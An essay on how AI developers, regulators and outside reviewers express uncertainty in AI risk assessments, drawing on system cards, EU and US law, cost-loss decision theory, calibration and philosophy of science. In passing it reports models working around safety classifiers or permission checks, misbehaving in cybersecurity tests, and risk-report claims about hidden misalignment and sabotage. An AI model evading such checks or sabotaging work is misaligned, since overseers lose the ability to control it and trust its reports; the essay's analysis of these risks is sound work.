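# Reporting uncertainty in AI risk assessments for readers with unknown decisions

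## Who writes AI risk assessments, who reads them, and where judgment enters

An AI risk assessment describes what harm an AI model could do, how likely that harm is and which safeguards are meant to prevent it. The company that built the model usually writes it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few other developers publish one with almost every major release, and laws in Europe and California now call for documents of this kind. The longer ones run past two hundred pages, mostly test results, but the conclusions that people quote are judgments made by somebody inside the company, who weighed those results and chose a word to summarize them.

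Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 gives the company's overall view, as of 22 September 2026, that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, and catastrophic harm means a global catastrophe.

Suppose an official at the European Commission has to decide whether to investigate this model. She learns from that sentence that Anthropic saw no reason to hold the model back, which she already knew because Anthropic had released it. A hospital considering buying access worries that the model might invent a dosage or obey an instruction hidden in a referral letter. Anthropic did test for the second failure, known as prompt injection, and the hospital can make some use of those results, which appear elsewhere in the card, but not of the word "low". A citizen wondering whether to be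 alarmed cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Several documents usually lie behind such a verdict. The most general is the safety framework, a standing policy in which a developer names the dangers it worries about and commits to safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a novel biological weapon.

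Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report periodically. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, explains how the two kinds of document fit together. The risk report covers the threats and safeguards for all of Anthropic's models, and in each new card the company argues how far the new model changes that assessment. The verdict on Opus 5.5 therefore depends on a risk report that covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, two months before Opus 5.5 came out. Anyone who wants to check the verdict needs both the Opus 5.5 card and the risk report, parts of which Anthropic has redacted.

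Risk reports are new. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By the following summer, risk reports had a more definite structure. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims, most with a verdict in words. For example, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four claims support that last verdict, two of them rated "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Weaker verdicts can add up to a stronger one if the lines of evidence behind them are largely independent, but deciding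 whether they are takes further judgment.

Most people will never open either document. They can instead read the executive summaries, or the condensed model summaries that Anthropic (2026) publishes on its Transparency Hub website. But summarizing can introduce errors. The executive summary of the Claude Mythos 5 card put alignment risk at "low", while the body of the card put it at "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in a change note of 25 June 2026. When the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, someone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have noticed no change.

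Anthropic attributes the August move to increased uncertainty, after disclosures of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. "Increased uncertainty" could mean that the company now thinks a catastrophe is more likely, or that its best guess has barely changed but it trusts that guess less.

### Why more now rests on judgment

The older way to argue that a model was safe was to show that it lacked a dangerous capability. Assessors gave it tasks that any dangerous model could do, and if it failed, they concluded that the risk was low. Failing such an easy task is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability. Once models pass, the test is no longer informative, because passing shows very little about whether they could do the harder, dangerous task in the real world.

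Recent models beat the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tasks for assessing AI research ability, and the company did not run those tasks for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says the most significant factor in its conclusion about the model's ability to automate AI research was that staff had used it in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company also tracks how fast its research is going, but it leaves many of those indicators out of the public report. It acknowledges that it is less confident than before, partly because models now score at or near the top on its most concrete tests.

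Anthropic still runs tests in biology, but they are less informative, which leaves more to the judgment of human experts. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. The company plans to retire another test, on evading the screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. Anthropic also had specialists work with the model on weapons scenarios and rate how much it helped them, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. To its credit, Anthropic reports this disagreement, but someone who read only the headline conclusion would not suspect it.

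The tests always involved judgment too. Anthropic judges that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on an internal evaluation built from real engineering problems. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it scored refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. The choice to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than understating them is defensible, but in the card it looks like a detail of method.

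In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes", and adds that the decisions are good most of the time. Both claims seem right. The impressions of people who work with a model all day are evidence, quite possibly the best there is, but outsiders can't tell how good that evidence is.

### The readers and what developers must write for them

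The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, has the strongest powers of any reader. Since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena sets out, it can demand documentation (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), up to withdrawing a model from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A faint suspicion justifies requesting documents, but withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use is far more disruptive and requires much stronger evidence. So even this one reader has several decision thresholds, probabilities above which acting is better than not acting.

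Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, but does not specify what form the assessment must take. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that signatories may rely on to demonstrate compliance, gives more detail. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can express these estimates as a probability distribution, a matrix, or a single qualitative score such as "moderate".

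The Code's requirements on uncertainty are stricter than that list of options suggests. Signatories must leave a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessments, and the Code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one consideration. Their report to the AI Office must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. They need only publish a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

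The clause about past accuracy is hard to reconcile with the permission to answer in one word. A developer can learn how accurate its assessments have been only if it stated them in a form that events could prove wrong, and "moderate" is hardly such a form. Martino Lena makes a related complaint, that the Code lets providers decide what counts as an adequate justification. Lena would have the Office publish its own list of the points at which value-laden choices arise, so that every provider has to account for the same ones. This would make the choices visible but would not by itself produce an estimate that anyone could use.

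California deliberately took a looser approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind the state's Senate Bill 53. Legislating early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so the state lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in one incident of certain listed kinds, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. With each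 new frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It does not require them to give a probability, a range or a statement of confidence. But a company that had to defend describing a risk as "low" in court would benefit from a record of how it reached that judgment. This indirect pressure may turn out to be the strongest legal incentive in the United States to keep careful records.

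New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow the Californian model, so the duties are much the same. Developers must publish a framework and summaries of their assessments, but the law doesn't prescribe how to express uncertainty. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Ziosi counts Illinois among the states with a similar legal framework.

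The other readers have no official powers. Deployers, the organisations that use a model in their work, decide whether to buy it, which records it can access and who must approve its output. Under the AI Act, firms that build a model into their own products can expect documentation of its capabilities and limitations, but that is not an estimate of risk. Insurers need to know how often a loss is likely to occur and how large it would be. For a €100 million loss, a yearly probability of one in a thousand means an expected cost of €100,000 a year, and one in a hundred thousand means €1,000. An underwriter could call both probabilities low but could not charge the same premium for both. Members of the public use the redacted version to decide what to use, whom to believe and what to ask of their representatives.

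How much outside reviewers see varies from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it redacted nothing. A few weeks later, METR reviewed the section on automated research with far more access, including extensive non-public data, and with the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations therefore agree on what matters to a reader concerned only with catastrophe, but they may well disagree on whether the warning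 threshold had been crossed, which matters to other readers.

### What a probability means here

Nobody can count how often models of this kind cause catastrophes, so when risk analysts attach a probability to such an event, they mean a degree of belief. It describes how strongly a particular person, with particular evidence, expects the event. Bets make this precise. If a ticket pays €1 when the event happens, and someone would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 20 cents, that person's probability is 20%. A person's probabilities must also be consistent. Someone who gives 20% to an event and 90% to its not happening would consider €1.10 a fair price for a pair of tickets, one on each outcome, that always pays €1 in total.

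Two competent people can therefore assign different probabilities to the same event without either making an error, because they have seen different evidence or weigh it differently. So a reader needs to know who made the judgment and on what evidence.

For quantities, analysts usually ask for a range. An expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value (the median) that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The outer two enclose a 90% range. If the expert judges well, about nine in ten of such ranges will contain the true value. More exactly, the truth will land in the four intervals that the three values mark off with probabilities

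p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The argument over automated research shows why estimates need ranges. Anthropic argues that its models have not crossed the threshold, partly on the grounds that it sees no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress due to AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3. The estimate of 1.9 is just under 2, but if the true figure could plausibly be 3, the probability that it exceeds 2 is substantial, perhaps nearly half. A reader cannot tell how high that probability is without knowing whether "up to 3" marks the top of a 90% range or the worst case anyone could imagine.

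A range can be wide because of randomness that would remain even if the analyst knew exactly how the process worked (aleatory uncertainty), or because of ignorance about the process (epistemic uncertainty). Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the internal responses it monitored. Suppose the true rate were exactly one in 10,000 and each response were independent of the others. A million responses would then contain about 100 cases, with a 90% range of roughly 84 to 116 from chance alone. Now suppose instead that nobody knows the rate, and an expert's 90% range for it runs from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The range for the count becomes roughly 10 to 1,000. Almost all of that width comes from ignorance of the rate, and running the model longer doesn't reduce it unless somebody also finds out the rate.

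Many of the most important claims in a risk report concern unknown facts rather than random events. A given model either has a severe hidden misalignment or does not, and "very unlikely" describes only what Anthropic's staff believe. Further evidence could change that belief substantially in either direction, so a reader who treated it as a stable frequency, like the failure rate of a pump, would rely on it too much.

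### Structured expert judgment and Cooke's principles

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting them, and the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had to fill gaps in the failure data with experts' estimates. Spaceflight had a similar problem, with few launches and new hardware each time. This work led to structured expert judgment, the practice of obtaining and combining experts' estimates by a fixed, documented procedure. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out one of its most influential forms in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, by Cooke and Goossens, later reviewed 45 expert panels that used the method. In nuclear studies, 98 experts assessed 2,203 quantities, more than in any other field, while in aerospace 51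 experts assessed 161. Other panels covered volcanoes, dams, banking and infectious disease.

Expert judgment suits questions where relevant theory and measurements exist but nobody can in practice measure the quantity itself. Cooke and Goossens's example is the toxicity of a substance for humans, which no one will test by experiment but for which there are data from other species. The speed of light needs no expert panel because physicists have measured it, and there are no experts to ask about the inclinations of a god. Catastrophic risk from AI looks like a suitable question, at least in part, because there are many related measurements but no one wants to measure the risk directly by letting a catastrophe happen.

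A panel can also have different aims. It might take a census of what a profession thinks, or give each interested party an equal voice, which Cooke and Goossens call political consensus. Their own aim is rational consensus, in which the participants agree on a method before they know what it will produce. They need not adopt the result as their personal belief, but anyone who rejects it afterwards has to show that the method broke some condition of sound science. Disliking the answer is not enough. Cooke's four principles are such conditions, and he holds that any method has to meet them to deserve the name scientific:

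- Scrutability, or accountability: all data, including the experts' names and assessments, and all processing tools are open to peer review, and competent reviewers can reproduce the results. The plainer word is traceability.
- Empirical control: experts' quantitative assessments undergo empirical quality checks.
- Neutrality: the way of combining and evaluating opinions should encourage experts to state what they truly think, and must not bias the result.
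- Fairness: nobody pre-judges the experts before processing the results of their assessments. A famous name earns no extra weight in advance.

A degree of belief has no fact to match, so Cooke applies the second principle by asking the same experts other questions from the same field, whose true answers the analysts have or will soon have, and seeing how well they do. He calls these "seed variables", though "seed questions" is an easier term. The first principle is less absolute in practice than it sounds, since Cooke and Goossens offer their whole database to other researchers only in anonymised form.

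AI developers do not run their assessments this way, and the method would not fit perfectly if they tried. In a Delft study, someone with a decision to make commissions the work, analysts run it, and the experts come from various places. For a system card, the developer commissions and analyses the assessment, employs most of the people whose judgment counts, and sells the product, which makes neutrality much harder. Empirical control may be easier than it looks, since Anthropic's documents contain many numbers that experts could have tried to predict beforehand, from benchmark scores to the rate at which a model gets past its permission checks. Cooke and Goossens hold that without suitable seed questions, rational consensus cannot be achieved and the analyst should settle for one of the other two aims.

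## Why a verdict serves some readers and fails others

Whether a risk is low enough to live with depends on what the reader could do about it and what that would cost. Meteorologists worked through this problem long ago, because they too write for people whose plans they don't know. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article in the newsletter of the European weather centre ECMWF, describe the simplest case. A user will lose L if bad weather comes, but can avoid the loss by paying C for protection beforehand. With protection the cost is C, come what may. Without it the expected cost is pL, where p is the probability of bad weather. So protection is the cheaper choice when

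pL > C, that is, when p > C/L.

The user's decision threshold is C/L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the part of the loss that protection would prevent. If C is a tenth of L, the user should buy protection whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. L can include suffering as well as money, as long as the user can put a number on it. The forecaster doesn't need to know C or L.

### Three readers and one number

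Suppose an analyst assesses the chance that, within a year, someone will publish a reliable way to make a certain AI model leak any records it can read. A regulator could order extra safeguards, which would cost €2 million and prevent €200 million of harm, so its threshold for acting is a 1% chance. A hospital could keep the model away from patient records, which would cost €50,000 in staff time and prevent a €1 million loss, so its threshold is 5%. A translator who uses the model mostly for restaurant menus could spend €300 switching to another tool to avoid a €1,000 loss, so her threshold is 30%.

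If the analyst reports 3%, the regulator acts and the other two do not. All three can decide from that figure, even if the analyst doesn't know they exist.

Suppose the analyst instead writes "low", with a key defining it as 1% to 10%. The regulator still acts and the translator still does nothing, but the hospital can't tell what to do because its threshold lies inside the band. If it treats every value in the band as equally likely, the average is 5.5% and it should pay for protection. If it treats each doubling as equally likely, so that 1–2% is as probable as 5–10%, the average is about 3.9% and it should not. Its decision therefore depends on an assumption about how the analyst uses the word "low". Without the key, the regulator and the translator would have to guess too.

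A reader with a low threshold must accept many false alarms. A regulator that acts on well-founded forecasts of 3% will find that its action was unnecessary 97 times in 100, but it will still have been right to act. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith treat the fable as a problem of this kind. The villagers lose C in work each time they run up the hill, and L if they stay at home and the wolf comes. If L is fifty times C, they should run whenever they think the chance of a wolf is above 2%. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

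Evidence from real forecasts suggests that a plain yes or no fails readers whose ratio of cost to loss is very high or very low. Palmer and Richardson compared two ways of predicting whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day, over Europe in the summer of 2014. They used a single high-resolution forecast, which gives a yes or a no, and an ensemble, a set of forecasts run side by side, where the share that predict rain gives a probability. They scored the value to users from 0, for someone who knows only how often it rains, to 1, for someone with perfect foresight. The ensemble was worth more at every ratio, and the single forecast was worth nothing to users at either extreme. For example, someone who acts when the chance of rain reaches 2% wants to know about small chances, which a "no" conceals.

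People who worry about catastrophes are mostly at that low end. The comparison with weather forecasting has limits, though. ECMWF can check its probabilities against the rain every day, but without a similar check, a developer's 3% might be badly wrong. Palmer and Richardson's scale goes below zero for forecasts that are worse than no forecast.

### Decisions that need more than a probability

For a one-off choice between acting and not acting, a single probability is enough, even when the analyst is very unsure of it. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Her probability for the event is then 3%, the expected loss is 3% of L, and the hospital should do what it would do if she were certain of 3%. Richardson, in *Predictability and Economic Value*, acknowledges that the cost-loss model has obvious limitations. Two kinds of reader need more than it provides for.

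Some readers are deciding how much protection to buy. A hospital that has connected the model to its records can expect some trouble every year, most of it minor. It can book hours of technical help in advance at a price c per hour, and must buy any further hours in an emergency at a higher price k. If it books q hours and turns out to need D, its expected cost is

cq + k × E[max(D − q, 0)],

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Booking one more hour costs c, and saves k if the hospital turns out to need that hour, which has probability P(D > q). So it should keep booking as long as P(D > q) exceeds c/k. This is the cost-loss rule again, applied to one hour at a time. The hospital should stop when

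P(D ≤ q) = 1 − c/k.

The q that satisfies this is a quantile, the value that D has a given chance of staying below. If an hour costs €50 in advance and €1,000 in an emergency, the hospital needs the 95% quantile. It can't rely on the average, because needing 100 hours every year and needing 1,000 hours one year in ten and none in the others both average 100 hours a year, but the hospital should book 100 hours in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

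*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) makes the connection more generally, interpreting the standard ways of scoring quantile forecasts as betting and investment decisions, with yes-or-no probabilities as a special case. For a risk report, this means that different buyers need different quantiles. An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% values directly serves buyers for whom c/k is 95%, 50% or 5%. Others can interpolate, unless they are insuring against something so expensive that they need the 99.9% quantile, which lies outside the usual range.

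Other readers can wait or add their own evidence, so they need to know how firm the estimate is. If the hospital with the 5% threshold gets a report of 3% and decides today, it will leave the records connected, at an expected loss of €30,000. But suppose another month of testing will move the estimate either down to 1%, with 90% probability, or up to 21%, so that the average is still 3%. If the hospital waits for the results before connecting the records, it faces an expected loss of €10,000 in the first case and pays €50,000 for protection in the second, for an average of €14,000. Waiting is therefore worth up to €16,000. It would be worth nothing if the 3% were so well founded that no test would shift it.

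Firmness also determines how a reader should combine the report with her own results. Suppose the 3% is the share of hidden-instruction attacks that succeed, and the hospital will disconnect the model if the share is above 5%. Its own staff try 100 attacks and 6 succeed. If the developer's figure carries as much weight as 100 earlier trials, the combined estimate is 4.5% and the model stays. If it carries the weight of only 10 trials, the combined estimate is 5.7% and the model goes. The developer's headline figure was the same in both cases. (The hospital also has to know that the developer's trials were different from its own, or it will count the same evidence twice.)

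### Why rounding a report never helps its reader

The statistician David Blackwell studied this kind of loss in general. A report is a garbling of a fuller one if someone with only the fuller report could produce it by rounding, merging categories or adding random noise. "Low" is a garbling of "3%" because anyone with the number and the key can work out the word, though nobody can recover the number from the word. Blackwell proved that one report is a garbling of another exactly when every reader who maximises expected utility does at least as well with the fuller one. Kosenko (2021) calls this equivalence a cornerstone of information economics. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the result's restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

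A reader who has the number can always round it herself and act as she would have on the word, so the number cannot leave her worse off. Whenever rounding merges two different numbers, some possible reader has a threshold between them. Suppose half of an analyst's reports are 2% and half are 8%, and she labels all of them "low". Given the numbers, the hospital with the 5% threshold would leave its records connected at 2%, for an expected loss of €20,000, and pay €50,000 for protection at 8%, for an average of €35,000. Given only the word, it has to treat the risk as 5% every time, so its expected cost is €50,000 whether or not it pays for protection, which is €15,000 more per decision. The regulator and the translator lose nothing, because the numbers would not have changed what either of them did.

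The harder half of the theorem implies that no choice of bands is best for every reader. If one developer draws the line between "low" and "moderate" at 5% and another draws it at 10%, neither scale is a garbling of the other, so some readers would do better with the first scale and others with the second.

As Sato and Shimizu (2025) describe it, Blackwell's comparison concerns an individual decision-maker, but a published report has many readers, who react to one another and may include attackers looking for a weak safeguard. The comparison also unrealistically assumes that readers process numbers without effort or error. These limits are reasons to redact some details and to put a plain sentence beside the figure, but they don't justify leaving the figure out for readers who could use it.

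### Forecasting for readers nobody has met

All this assumes that readers can take 3% at face value. Nobody can check a single forecast of 3%, because the event either happens or it doesn't. With many forecasts, analysts can check calibration, that is, whether events given a 3% chance happened about 3% of the time. If the forecasts are calibrated, anyone who acts on them will on average have the losses she planned for, whatever her C and L. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves this for every payoff-maximising user. It also proves the converse, that if all such users can safely take a forecaster's figures at face value, the forecaster must be perfectly calibrated.

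Forecasts with a better accuracy score can still leave some users worse off. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Half of a long series of events occur, and a forecaster who gives 0% or 100% every time is right in 80% of cases. This earns a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.20, which beats the 0.25 for giving 50% every time. Now take a user who gains 0.9 if she bets on an event that happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, with the amounts reversed for a bet against it. She should bet on any event with a probability above 10%. If the forecaster always gave 50%, she would bet on the event every time and make 0.4 per round. If she trusts the 0% and 100% forecasts, she makes only 0.3, because she loses 0.9 whenever an event forecast at 0% happens. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no other bounded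 proper scoring rule (a score that rewards honest probabilities) would protect all users either.

Calibration does protect them. To measure the error, take each probability p that the forecaster used, let n be the number of times she used it and m the number of those times the event occurred, and add up the gaps:

Cal = Σ |pn − m|.

A user's regret is how much better she would have done, in total, if the forecaster had given the event's overall frequency every time. Kleinberg and colleagues show that for any user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, regret is at most 4 × Cal, where Cal is the forecaster's calibration error. If 40 events follow 1,000 forecasts of 3%, when 30 were expected, the calibration error is 10, and any such user's regret over the 1,000 decisions is at most 40.

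Ordinary calibration error is oversensitive. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% every time and half the events occur, for an error of zero. If each forecast then moves toward the actual outcome by its own tiny amount, less than 0.001, the forecasts improve slightly. But no two are now the same, so each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the measured error becomes enormous. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose U-calibration error, which is the largest regret of any user with bounded payoffs. Every such user is protected if and only if this error stays small relative to the number of forecasts, T. It is also easier to keep small. They give a method for which it grows only as the square root of T, while ordinary calibration error must in the worst case grow at least as fast as T^0.528.

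An assessor can estimate the largest regret any user could face by checking only users who have two options and a single threshold, like the regulator and the hospital. The largest regret among them is at least half of the largest regret overall, so the cost-loss reader is a better model of readers in general than she might seem.

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) points out, however, that bounds of this kind guarantee less than full calibration does. They ensure only that users couldn't have done better with a fixed action or a fixed remapping of their actions. Even full calibration doesn't make forecasts informative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency is perfectly calibrated. A developer that rated every one of its models at 3% might be calibrated but wouldn't help a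 hospital choose between two of them.

Developers can apply this theory almost directly to harms that occur often, such as successful prompt injections. They can publish probabilities, record what happens, and calculate how much the worst-off reader would have lost. The tools for doing this are improving. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces an error measure that bounds how much any user can lose and that analysts can estimate well from a small sample.

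Catastrophes are too rare to show whether forecasts of them are calibrated. Suppose developers assess 100 models and put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% for each, when it is really 1%. There is a 37% chance that no catastrophe occurs, so a clean record would not reveal the error. A developer that said 0% every time would also have a perfect record until the first catastrophe. The guarantees limit total regret over a long series in which the loss from any single round is capped, and they rely on good rounds making up for bad ones. They are little help if one bad round kills thousands of people or ends the series. An expert's calibration on other questions can still be a reason to trust their forecasts of catastrophes, but it is indirect evidence, and no theorem guarantees that it carries over.

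### Can a report be free of its author's values?

If every reader has her own threshold, the author should seemingly keep his own out of the report, but philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether he can. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that he can't. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

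Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. If the scientist "accepts" or "rejects" the batch, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the probability and let them decide, instead of accepting or rejecting anything himself.

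Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that to state that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p, so the problem comes back. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he conceded that the objection was weighty and added difficulties of his own, such as that physics textbooks don't attach probabilities to Maxwell's equations. Rudner's objection seems weaker if the probability is only the analyst's own degree of belief. She may judge it badly, and she has to decide when to stop thinking about it, but her fear of false alarms should not affect the number. Hatchwell also defends Jeffrey's answer in *Individual values and inductive risk*, using theories of rational belief.

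The more damaging objection is that values influence the evidence before anybody estimates a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates this with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given dioxin. Pathologists read the same slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and they counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree and settled the matter by majority vote. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer favours public safety over industry's interests, and counting them all as harmless does the opposite. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because other liver damage showed which rats had received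 the most dioxin.

Interpreting the counts required further choices. Countries that assumed there was a harmless dose allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed there wasn't. The study could not show which assumption was right, because 50 rats per dose were too few to detect one additional cancer per hundred rats. OpenAI's choice to score refusals as successes when testing GPT-6 Astra similarly shaped the evidence before anybody drew a conclusion from it.

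Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that scientists need not make these choices for their readers. They can run the analysis both ways and report a range, or state what follows with and without the assumption of a harmless dose. Betz cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a form of statement for each. Douglas had objected that someone must still judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic.

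An analyst who widens 3% to "somewhere between 0.5% and 40%" is much less likely to be wrong, but the regulator, the hospital and the translator would all be unable to decide. She has to weigh the risk of being wrong against the usefulness of the estimate, and her values could easily influence how wide she makes the range. A convention can remove most of that discretion. If every analyst gives a 90% range, however frightening or expensive the subject, the width depends on her knowledge rather than her fears.

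The difficulty returns when assessors report probabilities as words on a scale. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgments, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. Someone at Anthropic whose probability falls on the border between "very low" and "low" has to choose one, and will naturally think about which mistake would be worse.

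One way to find where an author's threshold has influenced a report is to imagine two teams assessing the same evidence, one that dreads delaying a harmless model and one that dreads releasing a dangerous one. Their reports will differ most over whether the risk is "acceptable". Suppose a delay would cost a developer €500 million, and a disaster would do €20 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear €1 billion. Delay is justified above a 50% chance of disaster if the developer counts only its own losses, but above 2.5% if it counts everyone's. Even if developers give some weight to other people's losses, a reader who learns only that the risk was acceptable cannot tell which threshold the author had in mind.

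If the teams report probabilities, they should differ much less, but they may still disagree about how to code doubtful cases. Suppose they review 400 transcripts of a model at work and find 2 clear cases of sabotage and 10 doubtful ones. The lenient team reports a rate of 0.5% and the strict team 3%. A reader who would act at 1% would act on the strict team's figure but not on the lenient team's. A reader who would act at 5% would not act on either, and she can see this if the report gives both. Jeffrey's remedy also works for coding individual cases, and the pathologists could have used it on their slides. A reviewer who thinks each doubtful case has an even chance of being sabotage can record that probability, which gives an expected rate of 1.75%, instead of forcing each case into "yes" or "no".

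Other choices can't be remedied this way. A team that fears delay may never commission the test that would have found the problem, and reporting a probability can't make up for the missing evidence. Speakers at the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting, argued that scientific advisers help choose which actions, events and outcomes are worth considering, as well as reporting how strongly they believe the hypotheses policymakers give them. An analyst who estimates the chance of a leaked record with perfect neutrality may therefore still help only the readers who were worried about leaks.

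## Defining the risk and breaking it into parts that readers can reuse

Before an analyst can report a probability, she has to define what it is a probability of. Under what decision analysts call the clarity test, a quantity is well defined if someone who knew every fact about the world, past and future, could state its value without asking what the analyst meant. "Catastrophic misuse risk is low" clearly fails this test. "Road deaths in France in 2027" nearly passes, but the all-knowing person might ask how soon after a crash a death has to occur to count.

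Sources use "risk" to mean different things. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, defines it as the expected size of the harm over a stated period. California's law instead covers events above a certain size. A model certain to do $1 million of harm a year has the same expected harm as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 billion that year, but only the second could cause a catastrophe.

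Suppose the analyst chooses the probability of a catastrophe and borrows California's threshold. She still has to fix the period, since 0.5% a year is about 5% over ten years. She has to name the model version and its safeguards, because a company may sell one model with strict filters to the public and looser ones to vetted customers, and a thief who copied it would have no filters at all. She must also say whose losses count, and what she is comparing the model with. A definition that settles all this might read:

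> A major attack is a deliberate attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The risk is the probability of at least one major attack anywhere in the world during 2027 if version 5 of the model stays on public sale with its safeguards of 1 January, minus the same probability if the developer withdraws version 5 that day and all rival models stay on sale.

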